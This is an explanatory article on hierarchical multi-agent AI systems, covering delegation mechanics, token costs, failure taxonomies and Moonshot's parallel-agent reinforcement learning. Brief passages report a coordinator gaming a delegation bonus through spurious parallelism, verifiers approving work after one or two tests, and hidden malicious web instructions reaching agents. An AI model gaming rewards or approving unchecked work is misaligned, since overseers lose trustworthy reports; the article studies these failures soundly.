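# Hierarchical multi-agent systems: coordinating models and the sub-agents they create

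## What are a coordinator and a sub-agent?

A hierarchical multi-agent system is a group of AI agents in which one agent divides a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines what they send back. The agent at the top is the coordinator, and the agents it starts are its sub-agents. Both run on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Common uses are software work and web research, where one request often breaks into independent parts.

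A model is one set of weights, the numbers produced by training. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one text. Thousands of instances of the same model can run at once. Instances read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users pay by the token. An instance's context is the text it can see when it acts, and the context window is the maximum size of that text. The weights don't change while an instance works, so it can't use information that has dropped out of its context, or never entered it, unless it looks that information up.

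A model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names an operation (such as reading a file or searching the web) and supplies the details. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the operation and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. An agent is a model instance that works this way until the task is done. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents almost the same way, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLM stands for large language model). A hierarchy needs little more than this, because an agent can start a sub-agent with another tool call. The harness responds by opening a new instance with its own context.

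### One delegation, step by step

OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, gives the example of a code review. A developer submits a proposed change and asks for three agents to review it, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The developer also asks the model to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings and return a single list in order of priority, with file and line references.

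The coordinator, which OpenAI's harness labels "/root", reads the request first. Here the user has already specified how to divide the work. If the request had been only "review this change", the coordinator would have had to choose the parts itself. It writes a brief for each part and calls the spawn_agent operation three times. The harness starts three instances, which work at the same time, while the coordinator calls wait_agent and pauses until a message arrives. Other operations let it send a running sub-agent more information, give a finished one another task, or interrupt one that is on the wrong track. OpenAI's servers run all these operations, so the developer does not have to write code for them.

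A new sub-agent starts with instructions, some background, a set of tools and a model. Anthropic documents all four for Claude Code, its coding agent. The instructions include a standing prompt for that type of sub-agent and a message the coordinator writes for the specific task. In its account of its research system, Anthropic recommends that such a message include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The background includes the project's written rules and a snapshot of the state of its files, but not the conversation so far. If the user mentioned an hour ago that the login code will be rewritten, a sub-agent reviewing security has that information only if the coordinator included it in the message.

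A sub-agent gets most of the coordinator's tools, except for a few such as the one for asking the user questions, and whoever defines the sub-agent can remove more. It also uses the coordinator's model unless the coordinator or the sub-agent's definition specifies another. OpenAI's review example doesn't offer these choices, because all its agents share one model and one set of tools.

A sub-agent returns a short result to the coordinator. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a sub-agent that reads a customer's full order history and passes on a summary, so that the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. In the code review, each sub-agent returns its findings and the coordinator merges them. If the correctness reviewer and the security reviewer both flagged the same unchecked input, the user should see it only once.

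The rest of the sub-agent's work never enters the coordinator's context: the files it opened, the searches that led nowhere, and the reasoning in between. Claude Code still saves each sub-agent's transcript, for 30 days by default, and the coordinator can resume a finished sub-agent with its full history. Claude Code can also create a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation up to that point instead of starting fresh. A fork also returns only its final result.

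Some parts of a task have to wait for others. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani (2026) describes a coordinator that was asked to build a small bookmarks manager and split the work into three briefs. Two sub-agents worked in parallel, one building the database layer and the other the rules for checking input, and each wrote a report. A third read both reports and then built the part of the program that answers web requests. The coordinator had to keep track of this order itself. The whole job used roughly 220,000 tokens.

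"Coordinator" and "sub-agent" are names for positions in a tree, and one instance can hold both, since a sub-agent may start and coordinate sub-agents of its own. Harnesses differ in spawn depth, the number of layers of sub-agents they allow. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default, and OpenAI's multi-agent feature sets no fixed limit. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, allows only one layer, according to its documentation, *Multiagent sessions*.

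### Who draws up the plan

A programmer could have built the same three-part review without a coordinator, by writing a script that sends every change to the same three prompts and pastes the answers together. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines which model calls happen and in what order, from agents, which direct their own process. A scripted review and a coordinated one can look identical from outside, but they can handle a new kind of input differently. If a change touches only the documentation, the script still runs its security review, whereas a coordinator can skip it or start a different kind of reviewer.

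Anthropic nonetheless listed its "orchestrator-workers" design among the workflows, presumably because a programmer still fixed the outer sequence of dividing, delegating and combining. The model chose only the subtasks. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) later introduced "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script for the task at hand, including which model each sub-agent runs on and whether it gets a separate copy of the files. According to the feature's documentation, a program then executes the script, and users can read it and run it again. This is still a fixed pipeline, but Claude writes it instead of a programmer. Anthropic argues that a pipeline written by people tends to be generic because it has to cover every edge case.

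A coordinator that is free to plan is less predictable, since two runs of the same request may produce different trees of agents. OpenAI's guide advises developers to prefer a single agent when they need a fixed, deterministic sequence of steps.

Delegation became a standard product feature in about a year. Anthropic's research system of June 2025 relied on long hand-written prompts to make its lead agent delegate sensibly. Simon Willison (2025), in the blog note *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quoted the instruction to create several sub-agents in parallel at the start, "typically running 3 subagents at the same time", and noted that Claude Code already passed some searches to a sub-agent through a tool call. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained sub-agents in March 2026, Willison (2026) found that coding agents widely supported the pattern. According to OpenAI's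 *Subagents*, Codex at first started them only when a user explicitly asked. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, which announced OpenAI's July models, lists parallel sub-agents as a beta feature for developers. OpenAI says these models are good at judging how many sub-agents to start and when. Its newer documentation describes an "Ultra" setting in ChatGPT under which the model delegates unasked, while most other settings still wait for a request. Anthropic also offers orchestration as a public beta in Managed Agents, and Claude Code delegates without a request when a task matches a sub-agent's description. In OpenAI's Agents API, which gives developers paid access to the Codex harness, delegation is a single setting, with a default of six sub-agents at once.

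### Hierarchies and their alternatives

A coordinator with sub-agents is one arrangement among several. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide published in April, describes five.

| Pattern | How the work moves | Anthropic's example | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-verifier | One agent drafts; another accepts the draft or returns it with feedback | Replies to customer support tickets | A verifier without explicit criteria approves everything |
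| Orchestrator-subagent | A coordinator hands out bounded subtasks and merges the results | Code review | News from one sub-agent to another must pass through the coordinator, and details drop out on the way |
| Agent teams | A coordinator starts workers that take task after task from a shared queue | Moving a large codebase to a new framework, service by service | Two workers can make conflicting changes without noticing |
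| Message bus | Agents publish events, and a router delivers them to agents that subscribe to the topic | Handling security alerts | A misrouted event fails silently |
| Shared state | Agents read and write one common store, with no coordinator | Research in which each finding may redirect the other agents | Agents duplicate work, or react to each other without end |

The orchestrator-subagent pattern is the basic form of the hierarchy, in which each sub-agent ends after returning one result. Agent teams also have a coordinator, but their workers stay active across many assignments and build up knowledge of their part of the project. In a shared-state system, no agent assigns work to the others, and if one stops, the rest continue, whereas a coordinator's failure halts the whole system.

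A peer team here means a group of agents that message each other directly and share the work, with or without a nominal leader. Anthropic uses the term "agent teams" for two different arrangements. The agent teams in the guide cannot easily share intermediate findings, so they are a hierarchy with long-lived workers. Claude Code's experimental "agent teams" feature, as Osmani describes it, creates a peer team with a leader, because teammates can message each other. For example, the agent building a search function tells the agent building the search page what format to expect, without involving the lead.

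Real systems mix these forms. In one common hybrid that Anthropic mentions, a coordinator runs the overall job and one collaboration-heavy part uses a shared store. Anthropic generally advises starting with orchestrator-subagent, which it judges to handle the widest range of problems with the least overhead, and switching to another form only where that one visibly falls short. This advice comes from practitioners, and the guide includes no measurements to support the ranking.

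### Role, lifetime and autonomy

People who ask whether capable models will end up as coordinators or as sub-agents tend to be asking about role, lifetime and autonomy at once. Role is the position a model gets in the tree. Lifetime is how long an instance keeps its context before it ends, measured in steps, tokens or hours. Autonomy is how much an instance may decide without asking the agent above it.

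A model can be both coordinator and sub-agent at once, because it is a set of weights, and one set of weights can fill every position in the hierarchy. In Managed Agents, a developer can list "self" among the agents available to a coordinator, which then starts copies of itself. Claude Code gives a custom sub-agent its parent's model unless someone specifies otherwise. If a coordinator starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, all on one model, there are thirteen instances of that model. One only coordinates, nine only carry out subtasks, and the three in the middle do both.

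Developers need to choose which model takes which role only when they mix models, and the documentation supports putting the stronger model in either role. In one Managed Agents example, Claude Opus 4.7 coordinates a researcher that runs on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same page recommends escalation, in which a coordinator consults a more capable model on the hardest subtasks, so the stronger model works under the weaker one.

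A sub-agent's lifetime is a separate choice, which the harness and its settings largely determine. In Managed Agents, a sub-agent keeps everything from its previous turns, and the coordinator can send it a follow-up later. Another developer could run the same model on the same subtask and close the instance after one answer.

Sub-agents vary just as widely in autonomy. One of OpenAI's sample configurations for Codex defines a code explorer that may only read files and is told not to propose fixes unless the parent agent asks for them. Osmani recommends "feature leads", sub-agents that receive a brief as broad as "Build the search feature", break it down themselves and start their own specialists. The coordinator above them never sees the details. Autonomy isn't tied to a particular model or lifespan, so either kind of sub-agent could run on the strongest model available or a cheap one, and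 for ten minutes or a day.

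## What does a coordinator gain and lose by handing work over?

A coordinator often runs on the same model as its sub-agents, so it could do most of their work itself. Delegating lets it give each piece of the task a clean context, run pieces in parallel, set separate permissions for each agent, and have work checked by an instance that did not produce it. However, delegating usually uses more tokens and leads to mistakes when agents working on the same task cannot see each other's contexts.

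### What delegation adds

Everything an agent reads stays in its context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes how files, tangents and half-finished thoughts accumulate over a long coding session, slowing the agent's responses and raising the cost. Its work can also get worse, for instance when a support agent has to diagnose a technical fault with more than 2,000 tokens of order history in its context. Anthropic considers a subtask like the order lookup worth handing over when it produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main job, and the coordinator can specify in advance what to extract. If the coordinator can't specify this, the sub-agent has to guess what to keep.

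Parallel work saves time if the pieces are independent. Three ten-minute reviews take thirty minutes in sequence but ten in parallel, plus the time the coordinator spends on briefing and merging. The coordinator can't finish until the slowest piece is done. In practice the saving is smaller, and Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. It regards thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel agents, since together they can search more material than fits in one context. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also values efficient use of context more than parallelism.

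Separate permissions limit what each agent can do. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, a sub-agent that reads web pages can run without tools for changing files, so a malicious instruction hidden in a page can do less damage, although a misleading summary can still reach the coordinator. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, separates the agents further by running each sub-agent on its own virtual machine, with its own browser and command line (*Devin can now Manage Devins*, 2026).

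A shorter list of tools can also make an agent more reliable. Anthropic has observed that agents with 20 or more tools often struggle to pick the right one. Its example is an agent with over 40 tools for customer records, marketing and messaging, which confuses similar operations on different platforms. Giving each platform its own sub-agent resolves the confusion, but the coordinator then has to send each request to the right sub-agent. Anthropic suggests first trying a search tool, which lets a single agent look up tools when it needs them and can cut token use by up to 85%.

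The last gain is an independent check. A coordinator can give finished work to a new sub-agent, along with the criteria it should meet and tools to test it. This hand-off loses less than most because the verifier doesn't need to know how the work was done. But verifiers are prone to what Anthropic calls the early victory problem, where they approve the work after seeing one or two tests pass. Anthropic recommends explicitly telling the verifier to run the complete test suite and to try inputs that should fail. It adds that stronger coordinators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their sub-agents' work without a separate verifier.

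### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's account of its research system, from 13 June 2025, shows most of these gains in one working product. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan to memory outside its context, because the harness truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens and could cut the plan. The lead agent then starts sub-agents, typically three to five at once, and assigns each an aspect of the question. Each one searches, evaluates the results, refines its next query and reports its findings. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to start another round. Finally, a separate citation agent uses the documents and the draft to find the source for each claim.

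On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of sub-agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. That is a relative improvement, and Anthropic did not publish the two scores. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the work among sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task suits delegation unusually well because each company's board can be looked up independently.

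Anthropic also analyzed performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. If so, part of the 90.2% gain probably came from extra tokens that a single agent could also have used, at least until its context filled up. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra tokens from the effect of dividing the work. Switching to a better model also helped: replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

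In Anthropic's data, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. The ratio suggests that a team used nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic's 2026 guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, gives a range of 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. It attributes the extra tokens to context that several agents each have to read, messages between agents, and the summaries they write for hand-offs.

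Anthropic reported that parallel sub-agents making parallel tool calls cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with its own early agents, which ran their searches one at a time. Because of that baseline, the result is consistent with Anthropic's later remark that teams often take longer than a single agent. The lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of sub-agents to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime, so one slow search could delay the whole system.

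Most of the early failures came from poor delegation. The lead agent started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. A brief as short as "research the semiconductor shortage" led one sub-agent to investigate the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded with more detailed briefs and rules about effort. Simple fact-finding uses one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison uses two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research uses more than ten sub-agents.

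### What it costs to read the same text again

Splitting a long task ought to save tokens in one respect. A model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the harness sends it the whole context again. Suppose the starting prompt has *s* tokens and each step adds *c* more. The agent reads *s* tokens at the first step, *s* + *c* at the second, *s* + 2*c* at the third, and so on. Over *n* steps this adds up to about

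*s*·*n* + *c*·*n*²/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so the total number of tokens read rises quickly in long runs. With a starting prompt of 10,000 tokens, growth of 2,000 tokens per step and a run of 100 steps, the first term is 1 million and the second is 10 million, so the agent reads 11 million tokens. At the last step, it reads about 208,000 tokens to add another 2,000.

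If five sub-agents could divide this job perfectly, each would take 20 steps and read 600,000 tokens, for a total of 3 million. But a perfect division is unlikely, because each sub-agent has to explore the same files and may repeat another's searches. If each needs 60 steps, they read 21 million tokens in total, nearly twice as much as the single agent.

The break-even point is the number of steps *m* at which five sub-agents read as much as the single agent:

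5 × (10,000*m* + 1,000*m*²) = 11,000,000.

This gives an *m* of about 42, so the five sub-agents can take about 211 steps in total, slightly more than double the original 100, before the saving is gone.

These figures leave out the coordinator's own reading, which would raise the total for delegation. They also leave out cache discounts, the lower prices that model providers commonly charge for text they have recently processed. These discounts help the single agent most because so much of what it reads is repeated. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price.

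| Arrangement | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 100 steps | 11 million | 1.3 million |
| Five sub-agents, 20 steps each | 3 million | 0.5 million |
| Five sub-agents, 42 steps each | 11 million | 1.5 million |
| Five sub-agents, 60 steps each | 21 million | 2.7 million |

With that discount, break-even falls from 42 steps to about 38.

Short tasks leave less room for waste. Under the same assumptions, an agent that needs only 10 steps reads 200,000 tokens, and five sub-agents read as many tokens after about 3 steps each. That is 15 steps in total, only one and a half times the original 10, and a sub-agent can easily use 3 steps finding the right file.

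Anthropic's multiples of 3 to 10 imply that real teams are usually well past break-even. In the 100-step example, the five sub-agents would each have to take about 76 steps to read three times as much as the single agent. Some of that extra work is presumably useful, as when sub-agents look at sources that a single agent would never have reached, and some is duplication, but the total counts both together.

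### Lost details and clashing decisions

On 12 June 2025, the day before Anthropic described its research system, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, advised developers not to build multi-agent systems. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a coordinator that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The coordinator asks one sub-agent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first misunderstands and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like a game graphic and moves nothing like the original. The coordinator then has to combine two parts that both differ from what it needed.

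Yan thought that copying the user's original request into both briefs would not be enough, because in a real product the request has usually developed over a long conversation, and the coordinator has often read files before deciding how to divide the work. Any detail from the conversation or the files might affect how a sub-agent should interpret its part. His first principle was therefore that agents should share their full histories rather than individual messages.

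Even full histories don't solve the problem when two sub-agents work at the same time. Both might understand the request perfectly and still produce a bird and a background in different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is making. This is the reason for his second principle, that actions carry implicit decisions and conflicting decisions give bad results. In ordinary software, these decisions include how to name functions and what to do with an empty input, and few coordinators would think to settle all of them in a brief.

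Yan recommended a single agent working in one continuous context. For tasks too long for that, he suggested a second model that compresses the history into its key details, events and decisions, though he conceded that this compression is hard to get right. Compression also makes the single-agent approach less different from delegation, because an agent that continues from a compressed history can lose details much as a coordinator that relies on a report can.

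The essay offered examples and experience but no measurements, and its criticism was narrower than its title suggests. Yan approved of Claude Code's sub-agents as they worked at the time, because they usually just answered a question and never ran alongside the main agent. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a later session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, in which information is lost as it passes between players.

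Anthropic uses the same comparison for teams that divide work by type, with one agent writing a feature, another its tests and a third reviewing the code. The agent that writes the tests doesn't know why the first agent made its choices. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the sub-agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing a task by what an agent needs to know for each part. One agent should write both the feature and its tests, but different sub-agents can research markets in Asia and in Europe. Different agents can also build the two halves of a web application once the interface between the halves is clearly defined.

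Another remedy, used in Anthropic's research system, is to let sub-agents save long results, such as code or reports, as files and send the coordinator only a reference. Anthropic found that this prevents information from getting lost between stages and saves the tokens that copying would use. It doesn't help a sub-agent that started without a crucial detail.

Cosine, a rival seller of coding agents, replied to Yan's essay with *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, which presented the company's own AutoPM as proof that agents can coordinate well. AutoPM delegates to several agents and scored 72% on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. But we can't tell from one team's high score how the same model would have done alone, and Cosine had a product to sell. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also replied, and found that Cognition and Anthropic agreed more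 than they seemed to. According to Plushcap's summary, the main point of LangChain's reply is that reading is easier to divide among agents than writing.

That distinction removes much of the disagreement. Two sub-agents can read the same page without affecting each other, and the coordinator can compare their reports if they conflict. But when sub-agents edit the same program, their combined changes can break it even if each did good work. Anthropic's sub-agents searched and its lead agent wrote the answer, whereas Yan was mainly concerned with agents that write code. Anthropic, too, excluded tasks with many dependencies between agents, and noted that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly be done in parallel than research does.

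### Cognition's change of position

Cognition started selling a multi-agent system of its own in March 2026. Devin could now split a large job among several "managed Devins", follow their progress, correct them mid-task and resolve conflicts between their results. The coordinator can also read their full histories, which partly meets Yan's first principle. Cognition justified the feature by saying that each sub-agent gets a clean context and a narrow focus. Its suggested uses include testing every page of an application and replacing one icon library with another in independent batches. In jobs like these, one sub-agent's decisions rarely affect another's.

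A month later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) attributed the change to models getting better at using tools, recognising the limits of their own context and distilling that context for others. He still saw little use for groups of agents that write in parallel. In the arrangements that worked at Cognition, only one agent made changes while the others contributed intelligence.

His clearest example is code review. A second agent, Devin Review, examines each set of changes that Devin proposes. It finds an average of two bugs per set, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. Cognition got the best results when the two agents shared no context beforehand, which seems to conflict with the principle of sharing as much as possible. Yan argues that a reviewer without the instructions has to reason backward from the code, so it can question things the first agent accepted,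 including an insecure design that the user had asked for. The reviewer also has a short context, while the first agent may have been reading files and fixing errors for hours. Devin then uses what it knows of the user's wishes to decide which findings to act on. Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms, so the benefit is hard to weigh against the time that repeated reviews take.

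Delegating larger jobs took more work than Cognition expected. Coordinators gave overly detailed instructions even when they had little context about the code. They also wrote instructions as if sub-agents had information that only the coordinator had. Sub-agents didn't by default pass on findings that mattered to the others, which Yan attributes to training that never required it. Yan expects further training to reduce all three communication failures.

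*The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast episode with Yan, describes how Cognition also tried a freer arrangement, giving Devin a tool to message any other Devin and create new ones. The result was chaotic, and it proved practical instead to have one Devin divide the work among others on separate machines. In his April essay, Yan also calls unstructured swarms mostly a distraction.

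In October 2026, Anthropic advised that using fewer sub-agents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

### How errors multiply

Some tasks succeed only if every part does. Suppose a coordinator splits a program into ten parts, each sub-agent gets its part right 95% of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If poor hand-offs lower each sub-agent's success rate to 90%, the chance falls to about 35%.

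A single agent that does the same ten parts in sequence faces the same multiplication, but it may notice a mistake in the third part while working on the seventh, because the third is still in its context. A sub-agent that sees only its own part can't do that, and the coordinator sees only the reports.

Checking each part makes complete success much more likely. If a verifier catches four errors in five and the sub-agents fix them, each part fails 1% of the time instead of 5%, and the chance that all ten succeed rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes another way to build reliable systems, through redundancy and consensus. With three independent attempts at each part and a majority vote, each part would be right 99.3% of the time and all ten about 93% of the time, but the sub-agents would cost three times as much.

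Real errors are rarely independent. If all ten sub-agents run on one model and get the same ambiguous brief, they may all misread it in the same way. When failures cluster in the same runs, the chance that all ten succeed rises above 60%. Checks and votes also become less effective, since a verifier on the same model may misread the brief in the same way, and a wrong answer wins a vote if most of the sub-agents make the same mistake.

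Errors also pass from one agent to the next when no agent checks for them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents forecasting the outcome of a prediction market. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, yet they still arrived at a confident probability. In another case from the same paper, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Discussion among agents therefore does not replace checking the evidence.

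In software, the damage can build up slowly. Cognition tried building whole products by letting agents merge their changes automatically, without code review. According to Latent Space, this worked for about two weeks with the best models of December 2025. After that, changing the colour of a button could mean finding ten versions of it, one in a slightly different shade. Each change might well have passed a test on its own, so checks on individual parts would not necessarily have prevented this.

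### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

The most widely used classification of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Human experts closely analyzed 150 traces, the written records of complete runs, and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model then applied these labels to 1,642 traces. Its labels agreed with the experts' 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

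The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They ran on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
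| Verification | about 24% | Approving wrong results (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); ending too early (6.2%) |

Withholding information accounts for only 0.8% of the failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, though Yan's essay might lead readers to expect lost information to dominate. This is weaker evidence against Yan than it looks, because an annotator reading a trace can seldom tell that a detail was missing from a brief. The annotator sees a sub-agent doing the wrong thing and could reasonably label it as disobeying the specification or drifting off the task. On the other hand, single agents also repeat steps and fail to stop, so the shares don't measure only the failures that teamwork causes.

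The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports a different classification, which covers only hand-offs. It comes from the designers of a system called AgentAsk, who distinguish data gaps (information is missing), referential drift (a reference comes to mean something else), signal corruption (the content arrives wrong) and capability gaps (the receiving agent cannot do what the message requires). Yan's background in the style of Super Mario Bros. would probably count as referential drift. A coordinator could prevent that by describing the intended style, but a better brief would not fix a capability gap.

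Cemri and colleagues also tested two repairs on ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the roles of a software company. Clearer role specifications raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same underlying model. Changing the workflow to include a check against the overall objective raised it by 15.6 points. Many failures remained after both repairs. The team concluded that better models would not be enough without better organisation of the agents.

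The models in that study are now old, and the exact shares probably no longer hold. Researchers who have applied the categories to newer agents still find verification failures. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which examines agents that investigate faults in computer systems, these failures strongly predicted that a run would fail. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model, and finds that verification failures remain common on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. When an outside rule set the timing of the advice, agents also often ignored it, though they did so much less often on a second benchmark, τ²-bench.

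MAST is also limited for newer uses of agents because its traces come from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that act for different people or organisations and hold private information. Some failures it lists have no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another has the capability it needs. Others occur in both settings, including delegation without integration, in which an agent hands work over but does not use the result.

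## How are models trained to create and direct sub-agents?

Yan attributed poor communication between agents partly to training that never required them to communicate. A developer can compensate with a longer prompt, as Anthropic did in its research system, or train the model to delegate well with little instruction.

There are two main ways to change the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good delegation, which usually come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A common method samples several attempts at one task and compares each score with the group's average. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that attempt. If success scores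 1, failure scores 0, and one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.75, and each of the others has an advantage of -0.25.

Reinforcement learning is harder with a team of agents because a run can contain hundreds of choices by dozens of agents but produce only a single score. Determining which choices were responsible for that score is called credit assignment, and the methods below differ mostly in how they handle it.

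### Parallel-agent reinforcement learning

The clearest public example of a trained coordinator is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in early 2026. Its launch announcement describes a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents that have no predefined roles and take up to 1,500 steps in total. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), explains the training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning.

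The training tasks are hard to finish one part at a time. Some require searching many independent sources at once, and others involve long documents or many file downloads. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, but a single agent that works through the parts in sequence tends to run out of its allowed steps.

On each task, the coordinator repeatedly chooses between using a tool itself and starting a group of sub-agents. The sub-agents run on frozen weights copied from an earlier saved version of the model. When the run ends, a program scores it, and training updates only the coordinator. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small models as sub-agents and switched to larger ones later.

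The score has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ · *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The performance term measures the quality of the final result. The parallel term rewards the coordinator for starting sub-agents, and the finish term rewards it when they complete their subtasks. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much these two extra terms count.

The parallel term guards against what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the coordinator stops delegating and does everything itself. For example, an untrained coordinator might succeed on 40% of tasks when it works alone but only 30% when it delegates, because its briefs are poor. Reinforcement learning on the final result alone would make it delegate less, so it would never get the practice it needs to write better briefs. A bonus of 0.2 for delegating raises the average score for delegated attempts to 0.5, above the 0.4 for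 working alone, so the coordinator keeps delegating.

A coordinator can exploit that bonus by starting many sub-agents without usefully dividing the task, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish term reduces the reward for this, since sub-agents don't complete impossible or meaningless assignments. A coordinator could presumably still hand out trivial subtasks that always finish. Moonshot reduces both *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the final result is rewarded.

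Freezing the sub-agents simplifies credit assignment. Suppose five sub-agents report back and one report is misleading, but the coordinator discounts it and answers correctly. If training updated every agent according to the final score, it would reinforce the misleading report along with the four good ones. When the sub-agents are frozen, training updates only the coordinator, and their reports are inputs it can use well or badly, like web search results. Freezing also keeps conditions stable, because a brief that worked early in training will still produce similar work later. However, the coordinator's own choices still share one score, and the sub-agents can't learn to write better reports.

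### Critical steps

Moonshot limits the length of a run by its critical steps, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A run consists of stages. In each stage the coordinator acts, and any sub-agents it starts work at the same time, so the stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (coordinator's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent).

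If a coordinator takes 5 steps and starts three sub-agents together that take 20, 30 and 50 steps, the run has 5 + 50 = 55 critical steps and 5 + 20 + 30 + 50 = 105 total steps. If the coordinator instead waits for the first two sub-agents to finish before it starts the third, the sub-agents run in two stages, and the run has 5 + 30 + 50 = 85 critical steps.

Adding sub-agents helps only if it shortens the longest branch. A fourth sub-agent that takes 40 steps would raise the total to 145 and leave the critical steps at 55. Dividing the original 100 steps more evenly, into 33, 33 and 34, would lower the critical steps to 39. With a limit of 60 critical steps, a coordinator that did all 105 steps itself would fail, while the parallel run would fit. The limit therefore pushes the coordinator toward balanced parallel work even after the bonus for delegating has ended.

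Critical steps measure time only roughly, because one step may be a quick search and another a slow download. They also don't measure total work, since twenty sub-agents running 50 steps each in parallel add no more critical steps than one sub-agent running 50.

### How much the swarm gained

Moonshot tested the swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch and a test of its own. In WideSearch, agents compile tables of facts from many sources. They are scored by item F1, which combines the share of required entries an agent finds with the share of its entries that are correct. Moonshot's own test includes reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

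| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with context clearing | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | – | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6% | – | 58.3% |

With context clearing, a single agent discards its history when its context gets too long, then continues. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 17.8 points higher than the plain single agent. Context clearing alone raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, about 80% of that gap, which leaves the swarm 3.5 points ahead.

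The same problem may affect the WideSearch result. According to the announcement's footnotes, the single agent ran WideSearch without context clearing, and any run that exceeded the context window counted as a failure. Some of the swarm's 6.3-point lead could come from avoiding those failures.

The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times.

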